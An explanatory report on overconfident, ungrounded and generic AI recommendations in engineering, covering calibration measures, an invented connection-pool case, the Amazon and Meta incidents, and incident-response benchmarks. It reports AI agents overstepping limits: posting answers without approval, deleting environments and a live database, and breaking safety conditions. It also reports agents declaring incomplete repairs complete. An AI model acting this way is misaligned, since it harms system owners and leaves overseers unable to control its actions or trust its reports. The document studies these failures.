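# Overconfident and generic recommendations from AI assistants in engineering decisions made under time pressure

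## What makes a recommendation overconfident, ungrounded or generic?

An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model that answers questions or proposes actions. Engineers use assistants to choose between designs, plan changes to running systems and find out why something broke. Many of the answers are recommendations, which tell someone what to do rather than state a fact or supply finished code. Engineers often ask under time pressure, when a deadline, a visible timer or losses that grow while they wait leave them less time than they would otherwise take.

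The language model inside an assistant writes text by repeatedly adding a small piece that is likely to follow everything before it. It learns what is likely from training text that includes a great deal about databases in general but usually nothing about a particular company's database. The model gets facts about that database only if the engineer supplies them or the assistant looks them up, as agents do when they read a log file or query a monitoring system. If neither happens, the model usually answers anyway. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) note in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* that when the supplied material lacks the necessary information, models often speculate or rely on what they absorbed in training.

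### Four separate faults

Complaints about bad advice tend to conflate four faults. A recommendation is wrong if acting on it fails to solve the problem or makes it worse. It is overconfident if it expresses more confidence than the evidence warrants, whether as a number or in words such as "definitely" or "probably". It is ungrounded if it does not rest on evidence about the specific case that someone else can inspect, such as a log, a measurement or a current document. It is generic if it would stay the same even if the decisive facts of the case changed.

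A recommendation can be overconfident, ungrounded or generic without having the other two faults, and it can be wrong without having any of them. Suppose an assistant reads a server's disk-error counter, finds it climbing and recommends replacing the disk, with 70% confidence. The disk turns out to be healthy because the counter was faulty. The advice was wrong, but it was grounded in a reading from that server, and it wasn't generic, since a reading of zero would have led to different advice. Nor does one miss show that the assistant was overconfident, because advice given with 70% confidence should be wrong about three times in ten.

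A recommendation can be grounded, specific and correct, and still be overconfident. Suppose a service has crashed twice, both times after an hour of rising memory use. The assistant cites both memory graphs and recommends switching off the image cache, which it says is "definitely" leaking. The cache is leaking, and switching it off works, but the assistant was overconfident because two crashes were only enough evidence for "probably".

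An ungrounded answer can be right and specific. For example, an engineer mentions that a build fails only on Windows machines, and the assistant, without having seen a log, suggests that the slashes in the file paths may point the wrong way. The suggestion turns out to be right. It is also specific, because the assistant would have suggested something else if the build had failed only on Linux.

Generic advice is often good. "Take a backup before you upgrade the database", with a link to the upgrade guide for the installed version, is correct, justifiably confident and easy to check. It is generic because the assistant would give the same advice for a database of disposable test data, where the backup would waste an hour. An answer such as "The cause may lie in the network, the database or the application, and further investigation is advisable" is too hedged to be wrong or overconfident,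 but no one can act on it.

An answer can be grounded without being true, even though a list of citations looks like proof. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) formalises this distinction. An answer is grounded if everything in it follows from the authorised evidence, and a checker can test this without knowing the truth. If the evidence is mistaken, a grounded answer can be mistaken too, while a true fact that the model recalled from training fails the test. Groundedness is therefore useful mainly because a second person can check it.

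Checking whether a recommendation is grounded in evidence has two parts. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) describes both in PROBE, a tool for diagnosing Wi-Fi faults from recorded network traffic. PROBE verifies that the traffic cited in a diagnosis exists in the recording and that it fits the verdict. It can also return a verdict of "insufficient evidence", but only if something in the recording, or missing from it, shows that the recording is incomplete.

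Reading an answer closely is a poor way to tell whether it is grounded. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) uses "grounding" in a stronger sense, requiring an explanation to make correct, testable predictions about what an intervention will do. It distinguishes grounding from coherence, the internal logic of the explanation, and from practical success. Models could fix a problem without understanding it, or correctly diagnose one they could not fix, and their explanations were equally coherent in both cases.

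### A service short of database connections

An invented case shows all four faults. A web service runs as four identical copies, called instances. Each keeps a pool of up to 50 open database connections, which requests borrow and return. The database accepts 300 connections in total. Requests start timing out while they wait for a free connection, and the engineer on call asks an assistant what to do. The assistant recommends raising the limit to 200 connections per instance and says this "will resolve the timeouts".

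This advice is common and respectable. *Connection Pool*, a documentation page for the widely used database library Sequelize, lists a larger pool as the first remedy for this exact error. But it also warns that the pool limit must stay below the database's own limit, and that separate processes do not share a pool. Its example gives two processes 45 connections each against a database limit of 100, leaving ten for maintenance and monitoring.

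The maximum number of connections is the number of instances times the pool size. It is now 4 × 50 = 200, which is under the database's cap of 300, but the change would raise it to 4 × 200 = 800. Problems might not appear in the first minute, since a pool normally opens connections only as requests need them. Under load, though, the four instances would reach the cap, and Render, a hosting company, warns that a database at its cap returns errors instead of queuing extra connections. Requests that had been waiting, some of them successfully, would then fail, and so would any other program that uses the same database. Raising the cap would not be a quick fix, because an administrator can set it only when the server starts, according to PostgreSQL's *Connections and Authentication*, the manual page for one of the most common databases.

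A grounded answer, by contrast, cites the database's configuration, where the cap is 300. It also cites monitoring data showing that all 200 permitted connections are busy and that the wait for a free one rose from a few milliseconds to over 20 seconds just after the last release. Finally, it cites the database's slow-query log, which shows a query that takes 4 seconds and first appeared with that release. It recommends rolling back the release and leaving the limit unchanged.

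Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, shows why this is better advice. The average number of busy connections equals requests per second times the seconds each request holds a connection. Suppose the service handles 1,000 requests a second. When each held a connection for 0.05 seconds, 50 connections were busy on average. If a tenth of the requests now run the 4-second query, the service needs 900 × 0.05 + 100 × 4 = 445 connections. The database accepts only 300, whatever the pool setting. Removing the query brings the need back to 50.

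node-postgres' *Pool Sizing*, a guide to another database library, works through nearly the same case: four instances and a database limit of 200. Its author would give each instance 20 or 25 connections, though 50 would just fit, and would respond to a shortage by looking at the queries first.

### Calibration, overconfidence and over-reliance

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If an assistant gives 50 recommendations at 80% confidence, it is well calibrated if 40 of them are right. Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the share of right answers. If only 31 of the 50 are right, that share is 62% and the overconfidence is 18 percentage points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure, and its main result for 11 models is 88% confidence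 and 79% accuracy, a difference of 9 points.

Average overconfidence can be zero even when an assistant's stated confidence is inaccurate. Suppose it gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and another 50 at 50%, and 70% of each group are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so average overconfidence is zero, but the assistant is overconfident by 20 points in the first group and underconfident by 20 points in the second. Researchers detect such errors by computing the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, take the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. In this example, the expected calibration error is 20 points.

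All of these are properties of a batch of answers, so they can't be computed for a single "definitely" that turns out right. Whether that answer was overconfident has to be judged from the evidence behind it.

Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. An engineer can distrust an assistant and still over-rely on it at three in the morning. Under-reliance is the opposite error of rejecting correct advice.

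Experiments usually report over-reliance as a share of the wrong recommendations shown, but they differ in which cases they count. Suppose engineers see 20 wrong recommendations. In 5 cases, the engineer had already chosen the same wrong action and keeps it. In the other 15, the engineer first chose the right action, but in 6 of those switches to the assistant's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes a traditional measure that counts every wrong final decision after wrong advice, which gives 11 of 20, or 55%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases where the person's first decision differed from the assistant's, which gives 6 of 15, or 40%. The traditional measure shows how often bad advice is followed by bad action. The second is a better measure of the assistant's influence because it isolates the cases where the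 advice changed someone's mind, but it requires the experimenter to record a decision before showing the advice, which many real situations don't allow.

### The change-one-fact test

A generic answer is hard to spot from a single reading, because it may happen to suit the case. An engineer can test for one by changing only one decisive fact, asking again, and checking whether the advice changes. In the connection example, that fact is the database's cap. Allowing 200 connections per instance would fit under a cap of 1,000 and cover the 445 that the service needs, provided the database could handle the extra work, but it would be harmful under a cap of 300. An assistant that recommends 200 in both cases is giving generic advice. If the engineer never mentioned the cap and the assistant did not look it up, the answer cannot depend on it, and the assistant would have done better to ask for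 it first.

The choice of fact matters because a good recommendation should often stay the same. Renaming the service, for example, should not change the advice. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) describes a procedure for grading recommendations by their stability when there are two options and no one can look up the right answer. The procedure puts the same question to a model repeatedly, rewords it, narrows its context (from managers to HR managers, say), and then moves to broader or related contexts. A recommendation gets the lowest grade if it reverses on repetition or rewording, and the highest if it holds through every variation. Whether a variation is reasonable must be decided independently of whether the recommendation survives it. Similarly, an engineer using the change-one-fact test should decide beforehand that the fact ought to change the answer,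 and should ask in a fresh session so that the first exchange cannot influence the second.

A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show how stable its recommendation is. Vardi and Sedoc asked models whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Two models reported 100% confidence, but both reversed their answers when the question was repeated and reworded. Another model was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet it made the same choice in every variation. Consistency is evidence about how a model behaves, and a consistent answer can still be wrong.

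An assistant that changes only its tone has not changed its advice. *DecisionPivot* (2026) tests models on pairs of yes-or-no cases that call for opposite answers. Across 2,400 pairs, one model gave the higher probability of "yes" to the correct case 92.3% of the time, but answered both cases correctly in only 74.1% of pairs. In the other correctly ordered pairs, the probability differed between the two cases but stayed on the same side of 50%. The engineering equivalent would be an assistant that adds "keep an eye on database limits" but still recommends 200 connections, so the engineer would still enter 200.

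### Why recommendations are harder to verify than facts or code

An engineer can look up a fact or test a piece of code, but a recommendation is harder to check because it depends more on context. *GT-FENG* (2026), a framework for scoring answers about legal rules, treats correctness as a relation between an answer and a context, so the same answer can be right in one context and wrong in another. For an income limit, the context is short enough to write down: which quantity, which jurisdiction, what date and whose definition. For a connection pool limit, it includes the database's cap, the other programs that share it, the traffic, the queries and the changes in the last release, and often no one person knows all of these. The node-postgres guide's author would normally look at the queries first, but once raised the limit to 50 for a reporting application whose few users each ran five or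 six queries at a time.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the consequences of advice and plans may also take days or weeks to unfold, and they want researchers to judge reliance by such outcomes where there is no known correct answer. Even then, usually no one has tested what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the engineer raises the limit to 70 per instance, which is within the cap, and the timeouts stop by evening. The change seems to have worked, but traffic has fallen to 400 requests a second, so the service needs only 178 connections, and the old limit of 50 per instance allowed 200. The timeouts would have stopped anyway, and they will return in the morning.

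It is still possible to check the recommendation, which means taking any step before acting that could show it to be wrong. For example, once someone has found the database's cap of 300, multiplying 4 by 200 and comparing the result with the cap takes a few seconds. Rereading the assistant's answer is not a check, because the answer does not include the cap.

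## What has happened when engineers acted on AI advice?

In March 2026, Amazon and Meta each confirmed that an employee had acted on wrong advice from an AI tool and that an incident had followed. Neither company quoted the advice in its statement, so outsiders can't judge how confident it sounded. The two cases show how an assistant's wrong answer can reach a live system, but tests on simulated and recorded outages better indicate how often the answers are wrong.

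### Amazon: advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website and app suffered several outages in early March. Retail technology teams reviewed them at a weekly meeting on 10 March, and press reports linked them to AI. In a statement on its corporate website, Amazon replied that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It added that its systems had let the mistake have a wider effect than they should have. The statement doesn't include the name of the service, the change the engineer made or the length of the disruption.

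The advice probably wasn't generic, since it came from a wiki about Amazon's own systems. Opening the wiki page might only have confirmed the advice. To find the error, someone would have had to compare the page with the system as it was in March, or at least notice how old the page was.

In its statement, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI". It treated the engineer's action as a user error and blamed its own systems for letting the error spread. Amazon is partly right, because a colleague who relied on the same wiki could have given the same advice and done the same damage. A limit on how far one change can reach protects against both. But the engineer would presumably not have made this mistake without the tool's advice, so the advice was also a cause, even if the missing limit mattered more.

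Press reports about internal documents describe a larger role for AI. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The factors it listed included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a "high blast radius", meaning damage that spreads widely. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI had disappeared from the document before the meeting. The note covered a period of months, while Amazon's count of one incident involving AI tools covers outages within a single week, so the accounts conflict less than they seem to.

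Accounts of new rules also conflict. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, relaying documents that Business Insider obtained, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review any code change to those systems and had to record the change in an approval tool. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction". Such rules apply whether or not engineers used AI to make the change, so Amazon's denial can be literally true even with these rules in place.

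The largest outage may have had nothing to do with AI advice. On 5 March, customers lost access to checkout, prices and account details for nearly six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that more than 22,000 users complained on the tracking site Downdetector and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". According to documents relayed by NDTV, 6.3 million orders were lost, and someone had deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. The documents link AI to a different incident on 2 March, when wrong delivery times at checkout led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. They list Amazon's assistant Q as part of the trigger. If only one incident involved AI tools, 2 March is the most likely date for the wiki advice, but this is an inference because Amazon's statement gives no date. The headline of Roytburg (2026), *Amazon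 puts humans further back in the loop*, nevertheless links the site's crashes to the wiki.

Time pressure in the Amazon incident is an assumption. Amazon's statement doesn't mention a deadline or an emergency. The nearest thing to evidence is a Financial Times report that several engineers were handling more incidents each day that needed a rapid response, which they attributed to job cuts. Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages, and the report doesn't concern the engineer who followed the wiki advice.

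### Meta: wrong advice on an internal forum

The Information first reported the Meta incident, drawing on an internal incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) adds that only the engineer was supposed to see the reply. An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta employees could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

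The exposure was internal. A Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

Meta's defence is that the agent only answered a question, and that a human could have given the same bad advice. Clayton said the engineer who acted on the advice would have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks". This is a fair point about that engineer, who could have tested the advice whoever wrote it. But it doesn't address the fact that the engineer who had consulted the agent never got the chance to read the answer and hold it back. The Verge also says that a person might have tested the idea further before sharing it.

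The incident is also a small piece of evidence about warning labels. It happened even though the post carried a footer saying that it came from an automated system, and Clayton said the employee's reply in the thread showed awareness of this. One case can't show how often such labels work, since a label that made someone stop and check would have left no incident to report.

Here too, the published accounts describe a question on a discussion forum and mention no outage, deadline or other time pressure. Citing Amazon or Meta as an example of what happens when engineers rush therefore assumes something that has not been documented.

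In some other well-known cases, the tool made the change itself instead of recommending it to someone who could check it first. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its coding agent Kiro alter a system, and Kiro deleted and recreated the environment. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption to a cost calculator, while Amazon described an event affecting one service in parts of mainland China. Tech Brew, in a shorter account, wrote that Kiro took down the whole cloud business for 13 hours. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev's coding agent erased a live website and years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent misidentified which system was real. Grigorev, who recovered the data, wrote that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the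 safety checks.

### How often assistants find the cause of an outage

Researchers test a model's diagnostic advice by giving it the records of a failure whose cause they already know. The records usually include logs, measurements such as memory use, and traces, which follow a request from one service to the next. The model has to name the component that failed and often the reason.

Older models did badly. OpenRCA, a set of 335 real failures with 68 gigabytes of records, appeared in 2025. The best model at the time solved about 11% of them, even with a purpose-built agent, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). In *ITBench* (Jha, 2025), agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios. Scores have since risen, but *DataTrace*, published in November 2026, says that even strong models solve well under half of OpenRCA.

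Some of those failures may not be the model's fault. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) examines an agent's wrong answers on OpenRCA. A second agent receives the correct cause and tries to build a chain of evidence to it from the anomalies that software had extracted from the records. If it succeeds, the first agent had the evidence and reasoned badly. Otherwise, the extracted evidence didn't support the correct answer, and the first agent could only have guessed it. In that case, an assistant would serve an engineer better by saying that the evidence is insufficient.

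Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (May 2026) tested that spring's leading models on incidents in Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run services across groups of machines. All scored below 50%. Tokenfeed reports 47% for Claude Opus 4.7, 46% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all of which now have stronger successors. Longer investigation did not guarantee a better answer, as Gemini averaged 83 steps per task and GPT-5.5 averaged 31.

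Results depend heavily on the test. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which has 754 cases of planted faults, the best accuracy among 11 models was 78% on one demonstration application and 68% on another. But in 33.1% of cases on the first application and 29.4% on the second, GPT-5, now an older model, named the right cause without having collected the evidence needed to confirm it.

Those ungrounded diagnoses would get full marks on a benchmark that grades only the final answer, but an engineer in the middle of an outage could seldom tell them from wrong ones. Some wrong diagnoses are bad enough to spot. On ORCA-bench, another test from 2026, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports, according to the survey of earlier work in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026).

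### From the right diagnosis to a working repair

Advice can be wrong even when the diagnosis is correct. In R2Act, a study cited by Fu and colleagues, 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action. An engineer who checks only the diagnosis would therefore miss many wrong recommendations.

Fu and colleagues' own test measures whether an agent can do the whole job. Each of its 20 tasks runs an application under simulated traffic with one or more planted faults, and the agent has an hour to repair it. A trial passes only if software confirms that the service recovers while traffic continues, that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and that the agent has damaged no data and changed nothing outside its permitted scope. No engineer filters the agents' actions, so the results measure the quality of the actions the agents choose.

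The best of the ten agents, at its best setting, passed 64.3% of its trials. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the weakest two agents passed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 improved substantially on its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 5, which passed 36% of the same tasks.

Half of the time, the agents took their first correct action within 3.3 minutes, and the other correct actions usually followed almost at once. In 1,638 trials the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but only 966 of those trials passed. In 340 of the failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered when the agent stopped, for instance because a backlog of work was still waiting. In 329 others, the agent broke a safety condition. In 38 of these, the agent had already fixed a connection pool and then raised it above its ceiling, which is close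 to the bad advice in the invented connection-pool case.

Agents also reported success after incomplete repairs. On the tasks with several faults, they carried out only part of the repair in 595 trials. They declared the work complete in 549 of those (92%), but only 15 of the 595 passed. An engineer who relied on the agent's report would usually have left the service broken.

Fu and colleagues ran eight of the agents at five levels of reasoning effort. Between the lowest and highest levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the average cost of a trial grew to 2.3 times as much. With only 20 tasks, the gain in pass rate is too small to distinguish from chance.

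Agents score lower when conditions are closer to a difficult on-call shift. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents reached up to 72.6% success in diagnosis and 78.5% in repair on SREGym, a test that usually presents one fault at a time. Its own test is continuous, with about sixty faults arriving over an hour and around six active at a time on average. Each fault lasts between four and twelve minutes. Every two minutes, the agent gets up to 110 seconds to read the alerts, work out for itself which ones belong together, and act.

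The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Each fault earns up to three equal parts of credit, for connecting it with its alerts, then locating its cause, then repairing it. An agent that only connected every fault with an alert would score 33.3. The agents often completed the first two stages but almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active. These results are limited because Tian and colleagues deliberately included more faults than a normal hour would bring, and because at least one of the two underlying models, Kimi K2.5, was not among the strongest available by the time they published.

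Human engineers still did far better than automated systems in a direct comparison on databases. Fu and colleagues report that in DBA-Bench, a July 2026 test with 106 tasks on live PostgreSQL databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, given how much Claude Opus improved from one version to the next.

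AI assistants are cheap and quick to respond. GPT-6 Astra's average trial in Incident-Arena cost $3.28, and an agent can start work before the on-call engineer has reached a laptop. Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea, argues that agents can already do most on-call work and should be the first to respond. Hochstein (2026) discusses that proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to fix many incidents, but also expects that they will one day make a complex incident worse before a human gets involved. Even an assistant that is right about half the time can save an engineer many minutes of searching if its answer comes with evidence that takes seconds to check. Without that evidence, the engineer has to do the search anyway.

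### Invented packages and hidden assumptions

AI assistants may recommend software packages that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) checked 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models for invented packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended were invented, as were 21.7% of those that open models recommended. The invented packages had 205,474 different names. The study tested older models, from the GPT-4 Turbo generation, so these rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

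When an AI assistant recommends a package that doesn't exist, usually the installation fails and the engineer loses a few minutes. But an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. The installation then succeeds, which removes the only sign that the advice was wrong. Once the name is registered, looking it up in the public registry is no longer enough to catch the mistake.

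An assistant's proposal for storing or moving data can read well even when it rests on a false assumption about the existing system, and no error message will reveal the mistake. David Loker, a vice-president at the code-review company CodeRabbit, told Nolan about an assistant that wrote valid-looking code based on faulty assumptions about the company's systems. Loker said the code might have passed a quick review and would have brought down the live database.

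Loker also expects more of this at large, old companies, where much of the code has little documentation for an assistant to search. In Amazon's wiki incident, the documentation existed but was out of date. In both situations, the assistant lacks a fact it needs to give the right answer. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar problem, in which coding agents given incomplete instructions for operations work overstepped the limits of what they should do in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

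### What developers say about the answers

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of its users, 46% said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% said they trusted it. The most common frustration, reported by 66%, was with answers that are "almost right, but not quite". Yet 84% used the tools or planned to. Distrust evidently doesn't stop developers from asking AI tools for help, but a survey can't show whether it stops them from acting on the answers.

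An almost-right answer can waste more time than an obviously wrong one, because the engineer builds on it before finding the flaw. Nolan describes a July 2025 survey by Fastly, a company that speeds up and protects websites. Nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. The seniors surveyed shipped almost 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as the juniors.

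Nolan's explanation is that seniors catch mistakes that juniors often miss. That fits the numbers, but they could also be explained by seniors having harder tasks, on which assistants make more mistakes. The survey relies on developers' estimates of their own time, which leave out the hours someone else later spends on an error they missed. If Nolan is right, the 17% figure is too low, and the juniors' satisfaction partly reflects over-reliance.

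Nolan cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a prominent coding test. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people are becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", but this is one person's impression, and Nolan gives no figure for how common it is.

### What incidents cannot show

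The press reports an incident only when the AI's recommendation was wrong, someone followed it, the damage was large enough to notice, and someone was willing to talk about the AI's part. No one publishes a report when an engineer follows good advice and the service recovers, or reads bad advice and ignores it. Without a count of those cases, we can't use the incidents at Amazon and Meta to calculate any rate, such as how often following AI advice causes damage.

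Outages reported in the news can be a misleading guide to how often engineers follow wrong AI advice. As a hypothetical example, suppose engineers at each of two companies receive 1,000 wrong recommendations in a year. At the first company they follow 100, and two of those cause outages that reach the news. At the second they follow 500, but the company's systems happen to limit the damage from any single change, so no outage results. Only the first company appears in the news, even though its engineers followed 10% of the wrong recommendations and the second company's followed 50%.

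The lack of a comparison with people matters as much. Tech Brew quotes the analyst Holger Mueller as saying, "The bar for AI code is the human error rate." The same bar applies to AI advice. Engineers, too, have long misread outdated wikis, and colleagues give each other bad advice on forums. After an earlier incident, Amazon told The Register that it had seen no "compelling evidence" that incidents are more common with AI tools (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*). That statement is hard to assess without figures for how many changes engineers made with and without AI, and it is weaker than a finding that the rates are equal.

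Even the count of harmful cases depends on who classifies them. Amazon attributed the wiki incident to user error but also said that the engineer had followed an AI tool's inaccurate advice, so people compiling lists of AI incidents could disagree about whether to include it. If an engineer asks an assistant in a browser and then types the command by hand, the company's records may show only the command.

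Benchmarks avoid most of these problems because they count every answer, right or wrong. In tests such as Incident-Arena and SRE-Marathon, though, no engineer reviews the answer before it reaches the system, so the tests measure how often the advice is bad but not how often a person would have noticed.

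## How far can an assistant's stated confidence be trusted?

The confidence that assistants state on hard tasks is usually too high, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points, so an engineer can't rely on it to decide which answers to use without checking. It can still help an engineer decide which answers to doubt first, because in several studies, though not all, answers with higher stated confidence were right more often. Most of this evidence comes from quiz questions, mathematics and coding, and very little comes from engineering advice.

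### Probability and ranking

An assistant's stated confidence can be read as a probability if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Even if it is poorly calibrated, it can be used to rank answers, as long as those given at 90% are right more often than those given at 70%.

Expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy band by band, measures only the probability. Its formula is

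ECE = Σ (n/N) × |c − a|

where n is the number of answers in a band, N is the total number of answers, c is the average confidence in the band and a is the share of its answers that are right.

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p, written as a fraction, and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = Σ (p − y)² / N

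A perfect Brier score is 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. If an assistant states confidence p in an answer whose true chance of being right is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. The score also improves when right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, so it reflects ranking as well as calibration.

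AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC measures only the ranking, so subtracting 30 points from every confidence would leave it unchanged.

An invented example with two assistants and four recommendations shows how the measures can disagree:

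| Recommendation | Outcome | Assistant A's confidence | Assistant B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the release | right | 98% | 50% |
| Replace the disk | right | 94% | 50% |
| Restart the cache | wrong | 96% | 50% |
| Raise the memory limit | wrong | 90% | 50% |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0.445 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.434 | 0.25 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Assistant A's answers all fall in the top confidence band and average 94.5% confidence, but only half are right. Still, in three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence. Assistant B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the engineer choose which recommendation to check.

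### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues found that 11 models were overconfident by an average of 9 points, but the results differed greatly between hard and easy questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

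Those tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one in which only the difficulty changes. They give the model a person's sex and minimum age, and it guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculate the true probability from American life tables. With a margin of one year, the hardest version, average confidence was 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. Confidence therefore changed much less than the true probability did, a pattern psychologists have long seen in people. If this carries over to engineering, an assistant's confidence will be most inflated on the difficult faults for which engineers most need help.

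Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were far better calibrated on this test, with an expected calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the other models. Their guesses were barely more accurate (54.2% against 52.8%), so the improvement came almost entirely from their stated confidence. But the comparison is imperfect because the other group included some much smaller models, and GPT-4o, the best calibrated of that group, had an error of 0.085. All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025.

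*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including some newer ones, on 200 unpublished four-option questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. A 0.002 lead over one person is not meaningful, and the volunteer had the lowest expected calibration error of all.

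The same results show why an engineer can't subtract a fixed amount from an assistant's stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. More reasoning effort generally helped. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. A correction that suits one model may also be wrong for its successor, because newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.227.

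### Forecasts six times too high

A study of open mathematical problems found one of the largest gaps between confidence and success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%.

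| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's forecasts had an expected calibration error of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. However, the AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts ranked problems better than chance. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose those with the highest forecasts, though the size of the advantage is uncertain because the model solved only nine problems in total.

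Part of the overconfidence probably comes from how the model chose the problems. Anyone who uses imperfect estimates to pick the most promising items from a large pool will pick many that they have overrated. The same thing can happen when an assistant considers several possible causes of a fault and recommends a fix for the one it rates most likely. Even if its errors average to zero across all the causes, its confidence in that cause will tend to be too high.

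### "Probably" and "certainly"

Assistants more often express confidence in words than in numbers. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often seven models were right when they used each phrase, such as "fairly certain", and used that rate to predict the models' accuracy on new questions. The average calibration error was 8 percentage points when the new questions came from the same test, but 18 points when they came from a different one, such as law instead of medicine. For numerical confidence, the error was 17 points. A phrase is a fairly good guide if someone has measured its accuracy in the same subject, but the measurement doesn't transfer well to others.

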